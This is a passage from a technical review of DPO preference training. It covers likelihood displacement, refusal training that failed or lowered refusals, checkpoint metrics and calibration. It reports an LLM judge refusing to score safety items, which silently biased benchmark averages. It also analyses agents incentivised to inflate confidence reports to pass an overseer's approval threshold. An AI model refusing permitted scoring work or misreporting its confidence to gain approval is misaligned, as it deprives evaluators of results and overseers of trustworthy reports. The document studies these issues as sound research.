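With a beta of 0.1, a chosen reward of 0.85 means that the log-probability of the refusals rose by 8.5 on average, which makes a typical refusal about 5,000 times as likely as before. The rejected reward must have been 0.85 − 1.03 = −0.18, so a typical harmful answer became about a sixth as likely. Both changes went in the intended direction, so there was no likelihood displacement, and a developer who checked for it by plotting the chosen reward would have found nothing wrong.

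Menezes and colleagues attribute this to the margin scoring two finished responses, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates in its own response. If that response starts with the first step of the harmful instructions, the model usually continues with the rest.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a refusal is 40 tokens long and the gain of 8.5 is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 24% more likely. A model that used to open with a refusal in 1 of 1,000 answers would now do so in about 1.2. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, it would never open with one. The gain may also come mostly from the later tokens, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict after an apology, but in free generation the model has to produce the apology itself.

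The first token counts towards the margin, but only as one term among dozens. Menezes and colleagues don't report its probability before and after training, so their explanation fits the results but is untested. A developer could test it easily by breaking the chosen reward down by token position, or by writing the first few words of a refusal and letting the model continue. If the model then refused fluently, DPO had taught it to finish refusals but not to start them.

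### Little data, few steps or a strong habit

Menezes and colleagues also mention a small dataset and a strong prior (the model was heavily inclined to comply before DPO began) as possible causes. Too little training may also be a cause.

A small dataset is the weakest of these explanations. It could explain why a model refuses familiar requests and complies with new ones, but this model complied with requests from its own training set. Four prompts are a small sample, but the model had trained on the full dataset three times, and its reward accuracy there was close to 1. Training on 28,400 public pairs also failed, which is slight evidence against this explanation, although it may have failed because those responses came from elsewhere.

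Too little training is harder to rule out as the reason refusals did not change. The team trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is low for adapters. Another developer used a rate fifty times higher to train an adapter with DPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, according to the model card on FriendliAI, a company that hosts models. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have changed Manacá's answers.

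Rounding does not explain the unchanged refusals. According to the card for another small model, Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct DPO HH*, the common 16-bit format BF16 can only store values about 0.00006 apart near a weight of 0.01, while an update at these learning rates is about 0.000001, so rounding can wipe it out. Manacá's margin rose, so its updates did take effect during training. Merging the adapter into the model's weights could still have erased them, but Menezes and colleagues tested the adapter unmerged and saw no change.

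Chen and colleagues' analysis shows how much difference a strong prior makes. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

$$c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x).$$

The reward margin is then

$$m = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + c\,\big],$$

and the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability only once $m$ reaches $\beta c$. In terms of the loss, it has to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below. Reward accuracy counts the pair as correct much earlier, as soon as $m$ is above zero.

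A margin of 1.03 at a beta of 0.1 reverses the order only if $c$ is at most 10.3, meaning that the harmful answer was no more than about 30,000 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model. That is a modest ratio for whole responses. Suppose the harmful answer, which the model wrote itself, starts at a log-probability of −25 and the refusal at −60. Then $c$ is 35, and reversing the order requires a margin of 3.5 and a loss of 0.03. At a margin of 1.03, the log-probability of the harmful answer is still higher by 24.7, which makes it more than 50 billion times as likely as the refusal. Even after the order has reversed, the model may still comply with a different answer, because the pair contains only one of the many possible ways of complying.

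The training signal also weakens along the way. DPO scales each pair's push on the model by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.26 at a margin of 1.03 and 0.03 at a margin of 3.5. Few steps and a strong prior are therefore two parts of one explanation: the stronger the prior, the further training has to go, and the slower it gets. A strong prior does not make the task impossible in principle. Chen and colleagues show that perfect optimisation would multiply the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by

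$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. With 90% agreement and a beta of 0.1 this is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, which would overcome a $c$ of up to 22.

In practice, training stops long before that. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tracked which response each model gave the higher probability in 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, the loss fell and the margin grew steadily. But at the step with the lowest validation loss, where a careful developer would stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The reference model had already ranked most of the other correct pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the model had begun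 to overfit.

Menezes and colleagues also asked an early version of Manacá's second-generation model four factual questions and told it to say so if it was unsure. It never abstained. When asked when the football club Flamengo was founded, it replaced one wrong date with another. Four questions is a very small sample, and the team tested this version before any safety training. But the result does suggest that the model rarely declined to answer for any reason, and that DPO would have had to create the behaviour almost from nothing.

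### When rankings do predict behaviour

If this explanation is right, ranking accuracy would have been a better warning than reward accuracy. The model could still have given every refusal a lower probability than the harmful answer paired with it, making ranking accuracy 0, while reward accuracy was 1. Menezes and colleagues don't report ranking accuracy.

Ranking accuracy tracks behaviour better when training keeps the model close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge a Pythia 2.8B model's answers to 500 training prompts. Early in DPO training, both measures rose. Once the weights had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. They then trained nine versions with a modified loss that varied the reference model's influence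 from none to twice the usual amount. The two measures agreed better when that influence was stronger.

They suggest this happens because pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability a model gained in its original training. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) instead attributes it to the responses that are in no pair, which the DPO loss leaves unconstrained. It also shows that the loss can fall without any improvement in either the win rate or the divergence from the reference model, which is roughly what happened to Manacá.

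Manacá's weights probably stayed close to the reference model's, so it would fall in the range where the two measures agree. But Chen and colleagues used a single preference dataset and a general measure of quality, and did not test refusals.

The FriendliAI card for the 4B model shows how easily the two kinds of accuracy get confused. Its developer trained the model on 5,000 pairs and evaluated it on 500 held-out ones. The first score was 0.498, about chance. The developer decided that this was a measurement error, rescored the same model with the implicit reward and got 0.666. The first score is ranking accuracy and the second is reward accuracy, so both can be correct. Training shifted the probabilities in favour of the chosen response in two thirds of the pairs, but the trained model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response in only about half of them. Correcting for length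 gives 0.592. All three scores come from teacher forcing, and the card includes no test of the text the model generates.

A second card on the same site does include one. FriendliAI lists a 0.5-billion-parameter model for answering questions about research papers, trained with DPO on 34 pairs after supervised fine-tuning. Over three passes, reward accuracy rose from 0.79 to 1.0 and the margin rose from 0.37 to 1.23, close to Manacá's. The developer then compared the model with its supervised version on 20 held-out questions. The judge came from a different model family than the one used to build the preference pairs, and it saw each pair of answers in both orders. It preferred the supervised version seven times and the DPO version four times, with nine ties. Perfect reward accuracy therefore came with no visible improvement, though the difference between seven and four could easily be chance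 and doesn't show that DPO made the answers worse. With so few pairs and so small a model, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Manacá result.

### What did produce refusals

The team taught the model to refuse through supervised training, following AnswerCarefully, a method from the Japanese open-model project LLM-jp. The model learns to reproduce refusals token by token, and the training mix also includes helpful answers to acceptable requests and general instruction data so that it doesn't refuse everything. In the first generation, this raised the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 0% to 75%.

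Supervised training acts directly on the opening of a refusal. The push towards each correct token is proportional to one minus its current probability, so it stays close to full strength while the first word of a refusal is unlikely. Unlike in DPO, the push doesn't fade when another response becomes less likely. This probably explains part of the difference, but the team did not run a controlled comparison, and the supervised runs also used different data, including 1,539 refusals in the second generation.

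Getting refusals turned out to be easier than keeping them to the right requests. The second-generation model went through three versions, all with the same 1,539 refusals:

| General examples | Helpful examples | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Acceptable requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 145 | 16 | 17 |
| 1,700 | 145 | 14 | 8 |
| 1,700 | 280 | 15 | 4 |

A developer who looked only at harmful requests would have chosen the first version, which refused half of the acceptable requests. The helpful examples added for the last version included answers to people who wanted to support a friend in crisis, because the model had been refusing to help them.

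In six further runs, Menezes and colleagues varied only the share of general data. Over-refusal fell from 11 of 34 requests with 10% general data to 2 of 34 with 50%, then rose to 4 of 34 with 60%. They recommend a share of about 40% but treat the result as exploratory, and the rise at 60% amounts to two requests in one training run.

For the final comparison, the team expanded the tests to 218 harmful and 184 acceptable requests. The chosen version refused 97.2% of the harmful ones, up from 1–3% before safety training. The best of four other Portuguese models, Tucano2-qwen, refused 70.6%. Each model wrongly refused 17 acceptable requests, with no overlap. The team searched the training data for passages of 13 words or more that also appear in either refusal test and found none. The larger tests presumably still contain the original 16 and 34 requests, which helped select the final version,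 but those are too few to explain a result this large.

### Errors in the evaluation

The 97.2% refusal rate comes from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, which counted six of the 218 responses as failures. Menezes and colleagues read those six and found four refusals in wording the program didn't recognise and one real failure. They don't explain the sixth. They put the true rate of harmful compliance at 1 in 218, or 0.46%.

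That rate may be too low, because the team describes rereading only the responses that the program had marked as failures. A response that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions would have passed as a refusal. They also report this manual check only for their own model. Some of Tucano2-qwen's roughly 64 apparent failures may also have been refusals in unfamiliar wording, although a great many would have to be to close the gap. Missed wording is unlikely to explain the DPO result, since the team found that the model's answers had not changed at all.

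Prompt format can distort a behavioural test just as badly. Manacá learned to answer after one fixed Portuguese introduction. When the team put questions in the chat formats of other model families, its average confidence per token fell from 0.66 to 0.35 and it went off topic, answering a question about photosynthesis with remarks about a photo. A test in the wrong format would have measured this confusion instead of the effect of training on refusals. The team tried this on only a few questions, again before safety training.

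They found a less visible error in the scores from a language-model judge. Their Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test in which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, has six safety items. The judge, Anthropic's Claude, refused to score two of them whatever the evaluated model had written. Claude's interface returns a refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so the scoring software left out those two items and averaged the other four, and nothing in the results showed that any were missing.

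The same thing had happened in all eight of the project's sets of MT-Bench results. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately. The omission probably wasn't random, since a judge is most likely to refuse the most sensitive requests, where scores matter most in a safety test. The final model averaged 9.00 on the safety items and Tucano2-qwen averaged 9.75, each based on four answers.

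## Refusal training that lowered refusals, and agent runs in which the largest margin did worst

DPO failed to make Manacá-1B refuse harmful requests, but it did not make the model worse. Refusal rates can fall further in models that already refuse most such requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on preference pairs that ranked refusals above compliance, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, with probability moving from the chosen refusals to harmful answers.

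### How the chosen response loses probability

DPO's upward push on the chosen response and its equal downward push on the rejected one act on the same parameters, so each also moves the other response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change of parameters raises each one fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_w - g_l$ changes them by about

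$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) = \eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \eta\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The difference between these changes is $\eta\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so the step widens the margin unless the two gradients are equal. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. That happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently larger. If they are parallel, with lengths 1 and 2, the chosen log-probability falls by $\eta$ and the rejected one by $2\eta$.

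These log-probabilities can fall a long way. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, was trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average chosen log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9, widening the gap from 11.7 to 128.6. The loss has no term that prevents such falls, though few developers would train for anywhere near that long.

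A higher beta doesn't remove the problem. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) analysed datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. They proved that the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has a probability above zero, however small. Beta affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but doesn't rule it out. The proof assumes that each response has its own parameter, which isn't true of real models, but they argue that a model with billions of parameters, trained on one label per pair, is not so different.

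### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. A single-token response shows how catastrophic displacement can happen. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

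In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, the first coordinate measures how negative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so the difference between them, (−1, 1), points away from negation:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

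"No" is now about 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, and the model answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by the fifth step, in all eight runs they kept.

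These figures give the largest drop between any two training steps. By step 25 of the OLMo runs, most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no", which is harmless. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at one stage but finished far above its starting level in all ten runs. The experiment rules out some explanations that other researchers had offered, such as long responses or conflicting training examples, because it had neither. It is weaker evidence of where a longer run would end.

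Long responses allow this to happen in a second way. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so training lowers the probability of rejected tokens at positions where no chosen token offsets the effect. This raises the scores of all the alternatives at those positions in proportion to their current probabilities. The score of an alternative at 0.70 rises seven times as much as the score of one at 0.10, so the most likely continuation takes most of the freed probability and unlikely ones can become even less likely. Similar text elsewhere is also affected because the model uses the same parameters for it.

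Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this "squeezing effect" in Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 11.90 and of the rejected response by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. Whether this does harm depends on what that output is, so if a model's strongest tendency is to comply, squeezing will make it comply more.

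Fisch and colleagues found that, in a simplified model that ignores word order, DPO moved probability towards responses that repeat a single token. This was the token that occurs most often in the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The chosen response also lost probability faster when the two responses were similar.

Displacement probably matters most when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such problems have only a few correct responses. An essay question has many good answers, so probability lost by one may well move to another.

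### Llama-3 and Gemma: two refusals in most pairs

For their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, 85% for training and the rest for testing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals ranked higher. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model picked the better one. They then trained each model for one pass over its own pairs, with a beta of 0.1.

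Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. This figure and Llama's come from the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. The preference pairs contained no incentive to be helpful, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Refusals fell because most training pairs were ties. Both models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused twice in nearly the same words. DPO then trained it to favour one refusal over the other, much as with "No" and "Never", and afterwards the model wrote the email. Across the training pairs, the log-probability of Llama's chosen responses fell by 48.1 on average, which at a beta of 0.1 is a chosen reward of −4.8.

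Ranking accuracy might have revealed the problem with Manacá, but it probably would not have revealed this failure. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response often remained more likely than the rejected one even as both became less likely.

The result also complicates the advice to train on a model's own answers. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) simulated DPO with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which appeared in no pair. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to the two unseen ones. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair were likely from the start, as a model's own answers are, because the rejected ones then took longer to approach zero probability. Razin and colleagues used the models' own answers, but two samples from a model that usually refuses tend to be two refusals, so the pairs tended not to differ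 in the behaviour being trained. In contrast, every on-policy pair in Manacá's dataset paired a refusal with a harmful answer, and the chosen reward rose.

Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the highest at which the loss still ended below its starting value. A lower rate might have done less damage in a single pass.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues derived a score that identifies the harmful pairs before training. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes along the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

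$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means the responses are more similar and predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. The score needed testing because its derivation makes two simplifications. It treats hidden embeddings as if training could set them directly, and it sets some coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

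They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions, and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the chosen log-probability fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Earlier work had blamed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, but it did not predict the falls. Two responses can share few words and still be similar by the measure used for the ranking.

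CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, so the refusal experiments used a version corrected for length. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers mostly scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised both models' refusal rates.

That 5% is about 18 pairs. At the batch size of 32, one pass through them is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset, so some of the benefit may come from training less. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and beyond that refusal rates dropped again. A developer could get much of the same effect by discarding pairs in which a judge gives both answers the same label, without using the score.

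### Sixteen configurations of a customer-service agent

The chosen reward was strongly negative in the refusal experiment, which suggests treating a strongly negative value as a warning sign. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, proposes a positive chosen reward as the best signal for picking a checkpoint. The evidence comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 customer-service tasks in four domains (airline, retail, telecom and banking). The model acts as the agent, talking to a simulated customer and calling tools, for example to cancel a reservation, and the benchmark scores the outcome.

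Tang used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, together with ToolGraph, a layer of software that guides its choice of tools. To build preference pairs, Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the turn where they diverged. The successful attempt's action became the chosen response and the failed one's action the rejected response. This gave 161 pairs. Tang trained 16 DPO configurations on them with different values of beta, learning rates and numbers of steps, ran each on the full benchmark, and tabulated three:

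| | Deployed run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |
| Steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Reward margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Outcome | Improved in three domains | Banking score fell to 0.01 | Forgot airline and retail skills |

A developer who picked the run with the largest margin or the highest accuracy would have deployed the third run, which severely damaged skills the model already had. Tang reports that, across the 16 configurations, those with a positive chosen reward improved the benchmark score, while those with a negative one showed forgetting.

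The three tabulated runs can't show that the chosen reward is a better signal than the margin, because other quantities change along with it. As the chosen reward falls from one run to the next, the margin rises and the rejected reward falls, from −2.80 to −4.21 to −6.21. The best run also trained for fewer steps than the other two. Stopping before the margin reached 3 would have selected the same checkpoint. The runs are good evidence that a larger margin can accompany worse behaviour, but telling the explanations apart would require runs with a large margin and a positive chosen reward, or a small margin and a negative one. Some of the other 13 runs may meet these conditions, but the table does not include them.

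The successful run's chosen reward, +0.03, is also very close to zero. If the logged figure includes beta, the correct actions became about 16% more likely on average, but only 3% if it leaves beta out, as Tang's formula for the reward does. With 161 pairs, changing a few examples could have changed the sign.

The gain in behaviour was also small. ToolGraph alone raised the average score from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO raised it to 0.355, equivalent to about six more tasks out of 375. In the airline and retail domains, DPO improved the score on 40 tasks and lowered it on 25. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, and choosing among 16 configurations makes a chance result more likely. There is similar reason for caution about the banking "collapse", because the score without DPO was only 0.058, or between five and six tasks out of 97.

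Tang used the same tasks to create the preference pairs, choose between the configurations and measure the improvement. Tang acknowledges that the results come from one model, have no error bars and do not cover unseen tasks. A later section discusses the bias from selecting and testing on the same data.

Two other failures in the study would probably not show up in the reward of either response. An earlier adapter, trained without ToolGraph's planning instructions in the prompt but deployed with them, lowered the score from 0.349 to 0.296. Its training rewards were measured under a different prompt from the one used in deployment. In telecom, about half of all attempts used up their 50 steps looking up phone lines and never took an action. The preference pairs taught the model which action to take, so they did little to teach it when to stop looking, and the telecom score barely moved.

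### What the sign of the chosen reward can tell a developer

The refusal experiments include the combinations that the agent study's table lacks. The chosen rewards for Llama-3 below follow from the log-probability changes that Razin and colleagues report:

| Run | Chosen reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, all pairs | −4.8 | Refusals fell from 74.4% to 33.4% |
| Llama-3, lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −2.8 | Refusals rose |
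| Llama-3, all pairs plus a supervised term | +2.9 | Refusals did not fall, but filtering did better |
| Manacá-1B, long run | +0.85 | No change |

The best of the three Llama runs had a negative chosen reward, so a developer who accepted only positive values would have discarded it. In that run, most of the rejected responses actually complied with the request. The refusals in the dataset likely lost probability to other refusals, which is benign displacement. Gemma showed the same pattern, with a chosen reward of −4.6 after filtering and +2.0 with the supervised term.

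Manacá's run, by Menezes and colleagues, is the opposite case: the chosen reward was positive but the answers stayed the same.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the relationship on larger models, Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained them with DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC at six settings each, then used a separate reward model to compare their answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 433 prompts. A higher likelihood of the chosen responses did not reliably mean better answers. A curve with a peak fitted the data with about a quarter less error than a straight line, so quality seems to have been highest at an intermediate likelihood. Very large gaps between chosen and rejected likelihoods were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO.

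They suggest that a slightly lower likelihood makes the model's output more varied and helps it with new prompts, while a higher likelihood goes with better recall of facts. If so, the best likelihood depends on the behaviour being measured, and a checkpoint chosen for pleasing answers could be a poor one for factual accuracy. They measured quality by a reward model's preference, a proxy that can mislead, as the section on over-optimisation described.

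Shi and colleagues propose watching the model's ten most likely next tokens instead. As the chosen response slowly loses probability, the entropy over these tokens (how evenly probability is spread among them) rises at first. If the entropy then starts to fall, other tokens have overtaken those of the chosen response. A fall in the ten tokens' total probability is a second warning, because the model then picks unlikely tokens more often. Both signs matched declining quality in the group's runs, but they too are computed from probabilities and can't show what a model will refuse or admit.

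The direction in which the chosen reward moves may be more useful than its sign. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a model that handles images and text, in which the chosen reward rose early and then fell steadily to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. A rule based only on the sign of the chosen reward would have accepted every checkpoint in the decline. A fall is still ambiguous, because in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments the answers at first improved as the chosen reward dropped. A sharp fall is a good reason to run a behavioural evaluation early, but the evaluation is still needed if the reward rises.

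### Losses that protect the chosen response

Several modified losses try to prevent displacement, and most of them change what the margin means. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{pos}} = m - \beta\lambda \max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big).$$

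In the worked example from the first section, the chosen log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected one by 30, for a margin of 2.5 at a beta of 0.1. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 5, the penalised margin is zero and the loss is 0.693, the same as before training. Suppressing both responses can therefore produce a large penalised margin only if the rejected log-probability falls many times further than the chosen one.

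A simpler fix is to add a supervised term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, to the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models trained this way. The formula for the margin stays the same, but the chosen reward is much less useful as a warning because training now raises it directly. This may be why the supervised term gave Llama-3 a healthy chosen reward in the refusal experiment but fewer refusals than filtering did.

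Gradient-Gated DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, instead weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two log-ratios, it replaces the margin with

$$m_{\text{gate}} = \beta\,(r_w - g\, r_l), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(s - \tau)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response, $\tau$ is a threshold of 0.10, and $\alpha$ is 50. When $s$ is 0.01, $g$ is about 0.011, so the fall in the rejected response's probability hardly counts toward the margin. In the worked example, the gated margin would be −0.47 instead of 2.5, and the model could reduce the loss only by making the chosen response more likely.

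Mouiche and Bahi compared methods by the change in log-probability on held-out data. The margins here do not include beta:

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response in every pair, whatever its probability, and helped little here. Cal-DPO trains the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. IPO and the gated method ended with the same margin but opposite changes in the chosen responses, and the two methods with the largest margins most harmed performance on unrelated text. These figures come from a model with 410 million parameters. Mouiche and Bahi also tested models of up to 7 billion and report that judges preferred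 the gated models' answers, but this again measured general preference.

Protecting the probability of the chosen response does not guarantee better answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and found that Cal-DPO, whose effect on probabilities looked healthy, scored less than half as high as plain DPO on two alignment measures (4.56 against 9.37, and 7.45 against 16.77). Cal-DPO was a competitor to the paper's own method, which uses difficult pairs for supervised training instead of discarding them, and different settings might have improved Cal-DPO's scores.

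Setting a target for the margin does not guarantee better behaviour either. Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, which penalises margins above the target. The chosen refusals lost even more probability than with DPO, and refusal rates dropped again. Fisch and colleagues gave each pair its own target by training the model to match the difference between an explicit reward model's scores for the two responses. A larger margin is then no longer better, since the right size depends on how much better the chosen response is. Their method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The basic version still constrains only the difference between two responses, so it relies on varied data to stop the probabilities of both from falling together.

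*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward with another function, so the margins are in different units from DPO's. To compare runs trained with different losses, a developer would have to recompute the plain log-probability changes of both responses for every run, as Mouiche and Bahi did, instead of using each loss's own margin.

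## Calibration after DPO: confidence that no longer matches accuracy

The DPO loss and the variants described so far depend on the probabilities a model assigns to recorded responses, not on whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Preference training could therefore make a model more confident in its answers without improving them. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with a mean confidence of 72%, and after training its accuracy is unchanged but its mean confidence is 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 2 points to 25, and ECE must now be at least 0.25, because it is never smaller than the overall gap. The reward margin would not show this change, because its formula includes neither accuracy nor confidence.

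Two experiments from 2026 found smaller and less consistent changes than this, although both left the model far from calibrated after DPO.

### Why the DPO loss does not reward calibration

A loss rewards calibration if it contains a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score, and it is strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the highest expected score. The Brier score is the best-known example. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, it is $-(r-\omega)^2$, where $r$ is the stated confidence and $\omega$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

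$$\mathbb{E}[S] = -(r-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $r$, and it is highest when $r = p$. If the model in the example states the same confidence for every answer, its expected score falls from −0.2104 at 72% to −0.2725 at 95%. Training on the Brier score would push its confidence back towards 70%.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the observed outcome. Suppose a model labels answers "Yes" (correct) or "No" (incorrect), and 70% of the answers in a group it cannot distinguish between are correct. The supervised loss on that group is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%.

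The DPO loss also contains logarithms, but it compares two responses. If both responses in a pair end with "I am 95% sure", training can make that sentence more likely after both answers, and the two changes cancel in the margin. The model could then claim 95% confidence in both right and wrong answers without increasing the loss.

DPO can also make a model overconfident when the chosen response is always the correct one. Suppose each pair in the Yes-or-No example contains the correct label and the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' formula for perfect optimisation, given in the section on Manacá-1B, implies that DPO would multiply the odds of "Yes" by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 23 million at a beta of 0.05. A model that started at even odds would become practically certain of "Yes", whereas supervised training would give "Yes" a probability of 70%. If only 30% of the answers were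 correct, the model would become practically certain of "No". Training usually stops long before this optimum, but it moves confidence in that direction.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in which an AI agent reports its confidence and an overseer uses the report to decide whether the agent may act. One of their propositions covers training objectives in which the reported confidence $r$ matters only through a term $h(r)$ derived from preferences, with no proper scoring rule. They list RLHF, DPO and KTO among these methods. These objectives do not penalise a gap between the reported confidence and the true chance of success.

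To show that training produces overconfidence, Lovén and colleagues need another assumption besides the lack of a penalty. They assume that $h$ never falls as confidence rises, and that it increases somewhere above the true chance of success. The reported confidence that maximises $h$ must then be higher than the true chance of success. They cite evidence that reward models trained on human preferences favour confident-sounding answers. But a dataset in which raters preferred cautious answers would violate the assumption, and training on it could lower confidence. The proposition also describes the optimum of the objective, so it applies to a trained model only if training gets close to that optimum.

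Adding a proper scoring rule would limit the inflation but might not end it. Suppose the overseer approves only reports of 0.9 or higher, and the true chance of success is 0.7. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty by $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$, so the agent still benefits from inflating its report whenever the reward for approval exceeds 0.04 on the same scale. This conflict leads to the trilemma in the title. If the agent's best action on some tasks is too unreliable for an honest report to meet the threshold, the agent cannot be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once.

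### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO on Qwen3-4B

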